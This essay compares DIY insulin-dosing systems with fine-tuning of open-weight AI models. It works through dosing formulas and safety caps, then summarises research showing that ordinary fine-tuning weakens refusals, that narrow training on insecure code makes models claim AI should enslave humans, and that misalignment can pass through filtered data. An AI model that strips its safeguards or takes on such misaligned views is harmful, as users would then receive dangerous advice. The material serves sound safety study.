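# DIY artificial pancreas systems as a precedent for people who fine-tune open-weight AI models

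## Two groups of users who take over the maker's work

A do-it-yourself (DIY) artificial pancreas is an automatic insulin-dosing system that a person with type 1 diabetes, or a parent, has assembled from an insulin pump, a glucose sensor and free software. The pump and sensor usually come from companies that hold regulatory approval for them, but the combination has no manufacturer. A much larger group now does something comparable with AI. They download a finished model, train it further on their own material, and end up with a model that its original developer never tested. In both cases, users change a finished product and take on work that its maker would otherwise do. Hardly anyone has written about the two together, so the facts come from separate literatures and the comparison is mostly inference.

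### Type 1 diabetes and the DIY insulin system

In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. People with the condition have to take insulin for the rest of their lives, and they work out each dose themselves from their current glucose, what they are about to eat and the exercise they expect to do. They make dozens of these decisions a day. In the University of Birmingham's *Patients are doing it for themselves*, Roberts, Moore and Quigley explain that too much insulin causes low blood glucose, which can end in coma and death if untreated. Too little lets glucose rise, which can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis (a build-up of acids in the blood, also fatal without treatment) and, over the years, to damage to the kidneys, nerves and eyes. A dose can't be taken back, and current rapid-acting insulins keep working for up to four to six hours,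 according to Templer (2022) in *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*.

Two devices do part of the work. A glucose sensor, or continuous glucose monitor, sits just under the skin, measures glucose in the fluid around the cells and sends a reading to a phone or other display every few minutes. An insulin pump delivers insulin through a thin tube under the skin, at a low background rate all day with extra doses at meals. Neither device on its own calculates how much insulin the body needs. In a DIY insulin system, a dosing program on a phone or very small computer does much of this calculation. With each sensor reading, it projects where glucose is heading and adjusts the pump's insulin delivery slightly up or down. The user still has to enter meals, so engineers call the system a "hybrid" closed loop.

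Templer traces closed-loop insulin delivery to the early 1960s, and for decades it required bulky bedside machines that drew blood from a vein. By the early 2010s many patients wore a modern pump and a modern sensor, but the manufacturers kept the data locked inside each device. Patients and carers first worked around this with Nightscout, free software that sent sensor readings to the internet so that a family could follow them from any device, according to O'Donnell and Quigley (2026) in *Transformations in Diabetes Care*. O'Donnell belongs to the DIY movement, and the article is sympathetic to it. The movement grew faster in 2013 under the hashtag #WeAreNotWaiting, a complaint about slow companies and slow approvals. That year Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and Scott Leibrand worked with others on a program that connected the sensor to the pump, and they later released the code for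 free as OpenAPS. The first commercial hybrid system went on sale in 2016. By June of that year OpenAPS had just over 87 users, according to diaTribe's *OpenAPS DIY Automated Insulin Delivery Users Report 81% Time in Range*.

OpenAPS ran on a minicomputer that the user carried. AndroidAPS built on OpenAPS's open code and moved the dosing program to Android phones, and Loop runs on iPhones. iAPS and Trio are newer programs. ADCES, the American association of diabetes educators, now counts AndroidAPS, Loop and Trio as the three programs that a skilled team keeps up to date.

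The term "do-it-yourself" overstates the programming involved. Self-builders follow detailed instructions to load prebuilt software and don't need advanced coding skills, according to *The Clinician's Guide to Understanding Open-Source AID Systems* (Downs, 2025), where AID stands for automated insulin delivery. The hardware can be more awkward. Some self-builders use old Medtronic pumps, sometimes second-hand, because outsiders have worked out how to communicate with those models.

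Estimates of the number of users vary severalfold because nobody holds a customer list. By 26 March 2024, 3,262 people had reported themselves as users on an OpenAPS form, and the project presents that count as a minimum. Researchers quoted by medwireNews say at least 9,000 people have used Loop alone. In January 2026, O'Donnell and Quigley gave "over 10,000" in one passage and "tens of thousands" in another, and Downs also wrote "tens of thousands" in September 2025. More than 10,000 is a safe estimate as of January 2026, though the real number may be much higher.

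These users are unrepresentative of people with diabetes. The Loop study that medwireNews covered followed 558 new users, of whom 91% were White and most were well educated and affluent. Their ages ranged from 1 to 71, so some of the people building the systems were clearly parents. Wexler (2022), in *Mapping the Landscape of Do-it-Yourself Medicine*, cites a survey in which 45% of users of automated insulin systems had a professional background in science or medicine. Others use DIY systems out of necessity. The case report *Initiation of Hybrid Closed‐Loop Artificial Pancreas System Improves Glycemic Control* notes that none of the main commercial systems is approved in China, which leaves patients there with DIY systems.

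### Open-weight models and the people who modify them

A current AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) set by training. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download those numbers. Open source in the strict sense also requires detailed information about the training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the download history of Hugging Face, the largest website for hosting models, and found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. A self-builder, or a more technical friend, can read every line of a dosing program, but someone who downloads a model usually cannot find out what went into it, and the weights are not human-readable.

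Fine-tuning means training such a model further on a smaller, more specific set of data, which changes its weights. It is popular because it costs far less than training a language model from scratch, which can easily cost millions (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). The cheaper methods of fine-tuning adjust only a fraction of the weights. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) cite research that puts the typical cost of fine-tuning at under 1% of the cost of the original training.

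Most large developers release their models with safeguards. They train the models to refuse certain requests and may supply filters to run alongside them, and some leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. The nearest counterparts in an insulin system are its dose limits and alarms.

Fine-tuning a model produces a derivative model. The term also covers compressed copies that fit on smaller machines, small add-on files called adapters, and blends of several models. Derivatives can have their own derivatives. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped these family trees across 1.86 million models and found one IBM language model with 146 descendants over five generations. Counts of derivatives vary widely by source. In August 2026 Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its Qwen models had more than 300,000, while Hugging Face's own report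 that month, quoted by Constellation Research, put the number at 151,448. The gap probably comes from different counting rules. In March Hugging Face (2026) had found about 113,000 Qwen derivatives by one rule and over 200,000 when it included every model tagged Qwen.

People who fine-tune or otherwise alter a model that someone else made are called downstream modifiers, or "downstream developers" in Williams and colleagues' terms. They include individuals, academics, start-ups and multinationals. Nobody seems to have counted them, but Longpre and colleagues break down model downloads in 2025 by type of developer. Unaffiliated individuals accounted for 39%, companies for 37%, volunteer communities for almost 10%, universities for 9% and non-profits for 5%. These shares include original models as well as derivatives, so they describe the modifiers only roughly. They do show that hobbyists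 have gained ground since before 2022, when companies had about 70%. Intermediaries such as lmstudio-community are also active, compressing and repackaging other people's models for ordinary computers. About half of the models on Hugging Face are hardly used, with fewer than 200 downloads in total.

Most people who modify open-weight models seem to have ordinary purposes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives translation, health questions and customer service as typical uses, and notes that a small model with good fine-tuning can beat a much larger one at a narrow task. *From Tokens To Agents* adds specialised fields of research and languages that the big developers serve badly. Some people modify image models to get a particular artistic style. Others modify models to remove the safeguards. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) found 12,360 repositories on Hugging Face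 connected with this, compared with more than two million public models on the site. No survey of motives covers the whole site, so the claim that most purposes are ordinary rests on that small fraction and on the uses that researchers describe.

### The maker's tasks

One company does the following work for an approved insulin system, or is at least responsible for it. James, Palmer and colleagues (2026) describe most of these tasks for approved and DIY systems in *Artificial Pancreas Implantables*. The column on AI models is an inference from how modifiers work and has no comparable published source.

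| Task | A patient builds the system | A user fine-tunes a model |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Companies design the pump and sensor, volunteers write the dosing program, the self-builder joins them and chooses the settings | The original developer designs the model, the modifier chooses the new data and the aim |
| Risk assessment | The self-builder weighs the risks, perhaps with a doctor or nurse; nobody has to keep a formal risk file | The original developer assesses the model it released; assessing the change falls to the modifier |
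| Testing | Experienced users try new versions first, then each self-builder runs the system on their own body or their child's | The original developer tests the original; the modifier tests the derivative, perhaps only on the intended task |
| Documentation | Volunteers write and translate the instructions | The modifier writes a description for the model hub, or doesn't |
| Updates | Volunteers publish new code and each self-builder installs it | The original developer may publish a newer model; the modifier has to fine-tune again |
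| Incident reports | Users warn one another online; companies collect reports about their own pumps and sensors | Users may complain on the hub, if they know which model they are using |
| Recall | Companies can recall a pump or sensor; volunteers can only publish a fix or a warning | The modifier or the hub can take the model down, but copies stay where they are |

James and colleagues write that without a manufacturer, the responsibilities "effectively vanish". They also state that DIY systems have no clinical trials behind them, which is wrong, since the OpenAPS project's list of studies includes a randomised trial that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 2022. Their claim about responsibilities may be right about legal duties, but it overstates the loss of the work itself, because volunteers do a lot of what a manufacturer would do. Downs describes panels of experienced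 users who test updates before general release. When disposable pump units of one type began to fail for users in Germany and then in the United States, the volunteer group Loop and Learn reported the failures in its newsletter. But none of these people has to do this work. O'Donnell and Quigley report that some maintainers have burned out and others have left for jobs in industry, and nobody is obliged to replace them.

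Volunteers who modify AI models are spread much more thinly than those who build artificial pancreas systems. Thousands of self-builders share a handful of dosing programs, so when one of them finds a fault, everyone using that program wants to know about it. Modifiers have produced hundreds of thousands of derivative models, many with one author and few users, and it is hard to see who would sit on the testing panel. Documentation, the one task that outsiders can easily check, gives some idea of the result. Laufer and colleagues found that a third of the models on Hugging Face had no model card, the standard page that describes a model's uses and risks, and that cards tend to get shorter with each generation of derivative models. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one important field of their description missing or wrong. Updates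 may be no more reliable, since Hugging Face estimates that active interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average.

Williams and colleagues observe that a modifier may also know only part of how the underlying model was developed, and so may not notice having weakened its safeguards, while the original developer cannot foresee every change that others will make. Self-builders are in a partly similar position. The makers of the pump and the sensor did not plan for the dosing program, and self-builders have no access to the makers' internal files. But self-builders do have the complete dosing program, a community that knows it well, and a strong personal reason to notice when it goes wrong.

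James and colleagues blame the trouble with DIY insulin systems on the lack of any organisation that has to keep the documents, control the versions and supply the evidence, not on open code. If they are right, the diabetes case could be useful to people who worry about open-weight models, because it offers more than a decade of experience with products that lack such an organisation. How useful it is depends on which parts of it hold for fine-tuning, and there is no reason to expect that they all do. For example, a self-builder wears the finished system or puts it on a child, whereas a fine-tuner can publish the finished model to strangers. The comparison therefore has to consider separately what the user changes, whom the law treats as the maker, how people learn about faults, who bears the harm, what can be recalled, and whether an organisation can later take responsibility for the whole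 product.

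## How a DIY insulin system calculates a dose

The core of a DIY insulin system's dosing program is simple enough to work through by hand. OpenAPS has published the design and calls the original version, oref0, a "fits-on-a-postcard" algorithm. AndroidAPS (now usually called AAPS), iAPS and Trio all run descendants of it, while Loop has its own algorithm. The program does the same arithmetic that people with type 1 diabetes already use to correct a high reading, but repeats it every five minutes, day and night.

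### One five-minute cycle

The program needs four quantities besides the sensor reading:

- The **basal rate** is the pump's background rate, in units per hour, on a schedule the user has programmed.
- The **target** is the glucose level the user wants.
- The **sensitivity factor** is how far one unit of insulin lowers that user's glucose.
- **Insulin on board** is insulin that the pump has already delivered but that has not yet acted.

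Users normally already have a basal rate, target and sensitivity factor from their ordinary pump treatment. The program calculates insulin on board from the pump's records. Most pumps count only boluses, the one-off doses users take for meals or corrections. OpenAPS also counts any basal insulin above or below the schedule, so insulin on board can be negative after a period of reduced delivery.

Suppose the sensor reads 180 mg/dL (milligrams of glucose per decilitre). The user has 1 unit on board, a sensitivity factor of 50, a target of 100 and a scheduled basal rate of 1.0 unit an hour. The program calculates:

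- Forecast: 180 − (50 × 1) = 130 mg/dL
- Extra insulin needed: (130 − 100) ÷ 50 = 0.6 units
- New basal rate: 1.0 + (2 × 0.6) = 2.2 units an hour, for 30 minutes

The extra 0.6 units is doubled because the pump has only half an hour to deliver it. OpenAPS's design page gives the forecast formula and explains in words that the program then finds the 30-minute rate needed to reach the target. The rate formula itself is in the code. The copy that tmecklem posted as *Determine Basal* on GitHub in August 2017 sets the rate to the basal rate plus twice the insulin requirement, which confirms the 2.2. Loop uses similar arithmetic. According to *temp basal*, a page in a user's copy of Loop's documentation, it adds a correction to the scheduled rate and caps the result at the user's maximum.

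A real system might choose a different rate, because the example leaves out the trend. The program also calculates how much glucose should have changed in the last five minutes, given the active insulin, and compares that with the change the sensor recorded. If glucose should have fallen by 2 mg/dL but stayed level, the 2017 code projects the difference over the next half hour and adds 12 mg/dL to the forecast. It then bases the dose on the lowest of several forecasts. If glucose is already falling faster than expected, the program doesn't raise the rate.

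The program sends the new rate to the pump, confirms that the pump received it, and reads the pump's records again to check that the rate is running. Five minutes later, the pump has delivered about 0.18 units, 0.1 more than on the normal schedule. The next reading arrives and the calculation starts again. Often the program keeps the current rate, but it can cancel that rate at any point. If the phone's battery dies, the pump continues at the current rate until the half hour ends, then returns to the scheduled rate. A lost connection in this example can therefore add at most the 0.6 units that the program had already calculated.

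### When the sensor is wrong

If the true glucose is still 180 but the sensor reads 280, the forecast becomes 230, the requirement becomes 2.6 units, and the formula gives 6.2 units an hour. If the pump ran at that rate for the full half hour, the user's glucose would, by the same arithmetic, head toward zero, which nobody would survive without treatment.

OpenAPS limits the insulin it adds in two ways. It caps the basal rate at the lowest of three figures: the maximum the user has set on the pump, three times the highest rate in the user's daily schedule, and four times the rate scheduled for the current hour. If the schedule is a flat 1.0 and the pump maximum is above 3.0, the cap is 3.0. OpenAPS also caps insulin on board. In oref0 this second limit covers only the extra insulin that the program has added through the basal rate, and its default is zero. Until the user raises it, the system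 can cut insulin when glucose is heading low but won't add any above the schedule to bring down a high, except to make up for insulin it withheld earlier. The 2.2 in the example therefore assumes that the user has raised this limit to at least 0.6.

The table applies the limits to both readings. It assumes that the unit already on board came from a meal bolus, that the rate runs for the full 30 minutes, and that the user's sensitivity factor is correct.

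| Limits in force | Rate after a correct 180 | Rate after a false 280 | Where true glucose ends up after the false reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 units/hour | 6.2 units/hour | 0 mg/dL |
| Rate cap of 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 80 |
| Rate cap, and at most 0.8 units of added insulin on board | 2.2 | 2.6 | 90 |
| Rate cap, and the default of no added insulin | 1.0 | 1.0 | 130 |

With the rate cap alone, the user ends up below target but above 70 mg/dL, the usual lower end of the healthy range. In practice, a single bad reading lowers glucose much less than this. When the next correct reading arrives, glucose appears to have dropped by 100 mg/dL in five minutes, and the program returns to the scheduled rate. By then the pump has delivered about 0.17 units too many, enough to lower glucose by roughly 8 mg/dL.

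A sensor that stays 100 mg/dL too high is more dangerous, because the program can order the maximum rate again in every cycle. The main safeguard is then the limit on insulin on board, but it restricts only the insulin active at any one time. As the old insulin wears off, the program can add more, and true glucose keeps drifting down. The low-glucose cut-off, which stops delivery when glucose falls about 30 mg/dL below the target range, relies on the same faulty sensor, so someone has to notice the symptoms or do a finger-prick test.

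Errors in the other direction do less harm at first. If the sensor reads 80 mg/dL when glucose is actually 180, perhaps because the user is lying on it, the program stops the basal insulin. Half an hour without it leaves glucose about 25 mg/dL higher than it would have been. Many hours without insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, but the user has more time to find the fault.

OpenAPS chose the rate cap so that a user could always make up for the worst malfunction by eating fast-acting carbohydrate. This is a sensible standard, but it works only if the user is awake or if an alarm or a relative wakes them.

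### Small boluses and fixed limits

The original program could not give boluses. Pumps limit the size of a bolus but generally not how often they deliver one, so a bug that repeated a bolus command could deliver a lethal amount of insulin. Repeating a basal command only makes the same rate last a little longer.

Basal changes work slowly after meals, however, so the later oref1 algorithm also gives boluses, called supermicroboluses. Before each one, the program checks the pump's history, whether a bolus is already running, and how much insulin is left in the reservoir. OpenAPS limits each bolus to a third of the calculated requirement, so two controllers dosing at once by mistake could deliver only two-thirds of it. AAPS now allows up to half the requirement, but by default no more than 30 minutes' worth of basal insulin, and never enough to exceed the insulin-on-board limit.

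In the example, the false reading of 280 would lead to a supermicrobolus of 0.5 units. Three false readings in a row could add 1.5 units in about ten minutes, and true glucose would fall towards 55. The rate cap doesn't affect these doses, but the limit on insulin on board does. AAPS counts meal boluses towards that limit in this mode, so a limit of 2 units would stop the additions after 1 unit. AAPS also allows some uses of supermicroboluses only with sensors it classes as reliable. If it detects duplicate readings, it switches to a mode that can reduce insulin but not correct high glucose.

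Users choose their own limits, but these can't exceed the "hard" limits in AAPS's code, which depend on the type of patient.

| Patient type | Highest basal rate (units/hour) | Most insulin on board, with supermicroboluses (units) | Largest single bolus (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Teenager | 5 | 13 | 10 |
| Adult | 10 | 22 | 17 |
| Insulin-resistant adult | 12 | 30 | 25 |
| Pregnant | 25 | 70 | 60 |

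These hard limits are too loose to make any particular setting safe. For the adult in the example, 22 units would be enough to lower glucose by 1,100 mg/dL. The limits mainly catch typing errors and very reckless settings, so the user's own, lower limit has to guard against less extreme mistakes. The user also picks the patient type during setup, and the app has no way to check it. The hard limits can also change between versions. AAPS's *OpenAPS features*, in the documentation for version 3.2, gives an adult maximum of 12 units for insulin on board, which the project has since nearly doubled.

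### What self-builders change

Approved systems differ widely in how much they let users adjust. According to *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, Medtronic's MiniMed 780G aims its automatic corrections at 120 mg/dL. It derives the sensitivity factor from the insulin it has delivered, and the user can't change that factor in automated mode. The iLet needs only the user's body weight to start and works out everything else, according to *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes*. CamAPS FX lets users choose any target from about 80 to 198 mg/dL, according to *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* lists flexible targets, customisation and a wider choice of boluses among the attractions of DIY systems, though approved systems can offer flexible targets too.

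The larger difference is in the algorithm. Lal, Braune and colleagues write in *Fully closed-loop systems* (2026) that OpenAPS has more adjustable settings than any other automated system, and that many commercial algorithms are trade secrets. Dana Lewis of OpenAPS is a co-author, but outsiders can check the claim about settings against the public code. Some self-builders have tuned their systems enough to stop entering meals. As of January 2026, no approved system was cleared for use without meal entries.

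A few people change the algorithm itself. Boost, a user-made variant for AAPS, doses more aggressively. Its author kept limits in it. The *Boost Plugin Tuning Guide* gives a default ceiling of 1 unit of insulin on board, above which Boost returns to the standard algorithm. Users can raise that ceiling to 12 units.

Self-builders also pair devices that no manufacturer has tested together. OpenAPS can in principle work with any pump that accepts temporary basal commands and any sensor that makes its readings available in real time. In practice, the choice of pump depends on what the manufacturer allows or what volunteers have reverse-engineered, in some cases through a security flaw in old models. The iLet is licensed for people aged six and over, whereas DIY projects have no licence and so no minimum age. AAPS instead offers tighter limits for children.

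The projects still forbid some things and make others difficult. AAPS tells users to connect only approved, working and unmodified pumps and sensors, so only the software is meant to be DIY. AAPS lets users change the multipliers of three and four in the rate cap but strongly advises against it. Users can enable Auto ISF, an experimental feature that can make the sensitivity factor much more aggressive, only in a development version. According to Loop's *Therapy Settings*, Loop puts "guardrails" on some settings and requires a fingerprint, face scan or passcode to change them.

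Copied versions of the software have also kept limits of this kind. iAPS uses the same two multipliers, and its *OpenAPS Main Settings* page gives the example of a user whose scheduled rate is 1 unit an hour at 7 am and 2 units in the evening. Three times the evening rate allows 6 units an hour, but at 7 am the maximum is 4, which is four times the current rate. Anyone who can edit the source code can remove such limits before building the app without the project's developers ever finding out.

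### Building the program

AAPS doesn't offer its app as a download. Its *Browser build* page attributes this to medical device regulations and says that people may build the app for their own use but must not give a copy to anyone else. Each user therefore has to compile the published source code into an app that a phone can run.

Building AAPS used to require a computer and Android Studio, Google's programming software, though compiling the app was never a good test of whether someone understood insulin dosing. AAPS now recommends building in a web browser, and mostly programmers who want to change the code still use Android Studio. A setup page helps the user create a private copy of the code on GitHub, GitHub's servers compile it, and the user downloads the app to the phone.

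Since September 2026, Google has required apps on certified Android devices in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand to come from a verified developer, and it plans to extend this worldwide from 2027, according to its *Understanding Android developer verification*. AAPS warns that the change affects how people install self-built apps. The extra burden may be small, since Google offers hobbyists free accounts for up to 20 devices without a government ID, according to its *Android developer verification* page.

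Users face a harder test after installation. *Completing the Objectives* describes the ten objectives they must complete to unlock all of AAPS's functions. They first connect their devices and practise with the controls, then have to pass a multiple-choice exam. A wrong answer locks the question for an hour, and the answers may be in a different order next time. For the next seven days, the app only suggests changes to the basal rate, and the user has to make at least 20 of them by hand. After a stage on how the program arrives at its suggestions, the app can reduce insulin automatically for five days before it can also correct high glucose. Supermicroboluses come later, in a stage that lasts at least 28 days. Automations, which are rules users write to change settings in particular situations, also come later. The mandatory waits alone add up to 76 days.

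This process selects people who are patient and willing to read, and it gives them time to discover bad settings while the program can do relatively little harm. Lal and colleagues argue that technical aptitude matters less than understanding that the system has no regulatory clearance and having time to set it up and maintain it. The objectives test whether users have that time. However, *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* says that DIY systems require more health and digital literacy than most people have.

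The program cannot check whether the settings are right for the user. Suppose the user in the example is twice as sensitive to insulin as the settings assume, so one unit actually lowers glucose by 100 mg/dL. The program would still forecast 130 and set a rate of 2.2, well within every limit. Glucose would actually be heading for 80, and the additional 0.6 units would take it down to 20. The repeated cycle gives some protection, because the program would cut the rate as glucose fell faster than expected. OpenAPS says that its design constraints make the system "extremely robust" to wrong settings. AAPS can also adjust the sensitivity factor from recent data, but by default only to about 71 mg/dL per unit, so the user would still have to correct the setting.

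The app also can't detect whether a parent took the exam for a teenager, or whether the user takes SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that raise the risk of ketoacidosis and that AAPS warns against. OpenAPS's *oref0* page leaves all of this to the user, who is "solely responsible for testing" the system.

### A readable rule with a limit on its output

People can read the dosing rule in these systems, which is one of the two features that matter most for a comparison with AI models. OpenAPS left out machine learning and complicated models of the body so that patients and clinicians could follow each decision. Some newer dosing apps add a language model, but the OpenAPS formula doesn't need one. Outside researchers have also made use of this openness. They rewrote the AndroidAPS algorithm for *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* and ran tests to confirm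 that their version behaved the same way. *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, from September 2026, describes a platform for testing the safety and security of diabetes devices, with OpenAPS as the controller. A user who doubts a dose can find the step that produced it, though few users will have read all the code, since the 2017 version already ran to hundreds of lines with several competing forecasts.

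A fixed limit can also hold down the dose when the calculation is wrong. The original program outputs one number, a basal rate, and compares it with a maximum before sending it to the pump. The pump ignores any command above its own maximum. Neither check has to detect a sensor failure or a programming mistake. This works because more insulin always pushes glucose down, and because users know roughly how much a unit lowers it. Supermicroboluses made the limits more complicated, but the output is still an amount of insulin. A language model outputs text, and no single quantity in that text rises with the danger, so someone modifying the model has nothing equivalent to cap.

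## What fine-tuning changes in an open-weight model

A self-builder who lowers the sensitivity factor in the earlier example from 50 to 40 can work out on paper that the basal rate will rise from 2.2 to 3.0 units an hour, and the rest of the program stays the same. Fine-tuning also changes numbers, but a modifier who printed out every one of them couldn't tell from the printout how the model will now behave.

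### A small correction to a very large table

A language model writes by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next, and its weights determine those estimates. To fine-tune it, the modifier collects examples, each with a request and the answer the model ought to give. A training program then adjusts the weights, a little at a time, so that those answers become more likely. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the new weights as θ + Δθ, where θ stands for the original weights and Δθ for the change. Training searches for the Δθ that makes this sum as small as possible:

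Σ −log p(answer | request; θ + Δθ)

Here p is the probability that the changed model assigns to the desired answer, and the sum runs over all the examples. With natural logarithms, an answer with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.5 adds only 0.7. The sum includes only the modifier's examples, so if none of them shows a refusal, nothing in the calculation favours keeping the refusals that the original developer trained into the model.

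Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A common cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and trains a correction to add to them. A model keeps most of its weights in large tables, or matrices. For one matrix W, the new version is

W' = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, and the modifier chooses a rank of 16. B then has 8,192 × 16 entries and A has 16 × 8,192, which makes 262,144 numbers to train. W itself has about 67 million, or 256 times as many. This is why an adapter, the file that holds B and A for each matrix, can be so small.

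The correction can still change all 67 million weights, because multiplying B by A produces another table of 8,192 rows and columns, in which each entry is the sum of 16 products. The rank limits how complicated the pattern of changes can be, but not how large the changes are or which of the model's behaviours they affect. For a matrix of this size, a rank-1 adapter has 16,384 trained numbers. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, a single rank-1 adapter has been enough to make a model misbehave on a wide range of subjects.

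### Refusals have no line of their own

A model's original developers teach it to refuse much as they teach it everything else. They train it on dangerous requests paired with refusals, or reward the safer of several answers, until refusal is the most likely response to such requests. This tendency depends on weights that the model also uses to translate, code and explain, so fine-tuning it for any of those purposes may change how it responds to dangerous requests. In AAPS, by contrast, the maximum basal rate for adults is a number in the code, and a self-builder can change many other things without altering it.

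A separate filter that checks requests and answers comes closer to a dose cap, because fine-tuning the model leaves the filter unchanged. But anyone who runs an open-weight model can trivially switch such filters off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. A downloaded model also has no external limit like the pump's own maximum unless someone adds one, and a person who modifies the model may never do so.

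The modifier can't easily identify the side effects of fine-tuning. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives Δθ exactly, but it doesn't show what each change does. Even the training data can mislead. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that was misaligned, meaning that it behaved in harmful ways its developer never intended. The researchers had it generate sequences of numbers and discarded any that contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666, or 187, the California penal code's number for murder. The remaining sequences would have looked harmless to a modifier, but training another model on them could still make it misaligned.

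Researchers have found ways to partly detect or predict what fine-tuning changes. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* cites work in which narrow fine-tuning left readable traces in a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could help predict how well a model would behave on particular questions afterwards. Most modifiers probably won't do this kind of analysis, but they can ask the model the same questions before and after training and compare the answers.

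### Ordinary training can weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues made that comparison in 2023 with Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. They used three popular datasets with no harmful purpose. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains conversations about images. The researchers followed the officially recommended settings for Llama 2 and trained each model for one pass through the data.

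They then gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table shows the share of requests whose answers were rated 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
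| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

When Llama 2 was fine-tuned on Alpaca, the number of requests that got the worst kind of answer rose from 1 of 330 to 53. Most requests still didn't get such an answer, so the training weakened the safeguards without destroying them. Safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected, so a modifier who tried only a few requests of another kind might notice nothing.

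Qi and colleagues offer two explanations. New training may overwrite some of the model's earlier training, or helpfulness and caution may conflict, so that practice at following instructions makes the model more willing to follow any instruction. Larger adjustments at each training step and smaller batches of examples generally did more damage, while extra passes through the data didn't necessarily add to it.

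Including some refusals in the training data reduces the problem but does not remove it. When the researchers mixed 250 safety examples into Alpaca for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate after training was 21.8% instead of 31.8%. It was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, still about four times the original 5.5%. A modifier who adds refusals but skips the test would not know how much of the problem remained.

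These models are old, and a 2023 result can't give the rate for a current one, but the problem has persisted. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer safeguard, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of a dangerous subject. The safeguard quickly stopped working after the model was fine-tuned on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also lists accidental damage to safeguards among the main risks of open-weight models, but it cites Qi and colleagues for this and adds no new measurements.

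### Narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour

In February 2025, Betley and others first reported a different kind of accident, in which training a model to write insecure code also changed how it talked about unrelated subjects. In a later paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial coding tasks. Every answer in the data was code with a security flaw that no comment mentioned. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks.

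The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Its answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, recommendations of illegal acts and praise for Nazi ideology. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the figure rose to about 50%, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. The effect also appeared in Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

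Models that the researchers trained on secure code didn't develop the problem, and neither did models trained only to stop refusing. Models trained on the same insecure code also avoided it when the requests openly asked for flaws, for instance to use in teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intention behind the answers matters as well as their content. If so, a modifier could cause or avoid the problem by changing a sentence of context around identical code.

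Stopping training earlier doesn't seem to be a simple way to prevent the broader change in behavior. The researchers checked the Qwen model every ten steps and found that the secure and insecure versions' answers began to diverge after about 40 steps, while performance on the coding task kept improving. Zhang and colleagues tried different training schedules on one narrow task and found no strong candidate for a version that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned. Other researchers are experimenting with an added penalty during training to prevent the broader change.

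Later work extended the finding to bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, with misaligned answers in up to 40% of cases. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and had between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights, so some were small enough for hobbyists to run at home. Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting misbehaviour as broad but uneven across questions.

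For someone with an ordinary purpose, a loss of refusals seems a more common accident than broad misalignment. Three ordinary datasets were enough to cause a loss of refusals, while few people have a reason to train a model only on 6,000 flawed programs. Most of the misalignment experiments also used data that was at least partly artificial. In one that used wrong answers written by people, the misalignment was closely associated with incoherence, which a modifier would probably notice. But broad misalignment is harder to catch than a loss of refusals. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so they could pass a test of refusals and still give a user malicious advice in reply to an innocent question.

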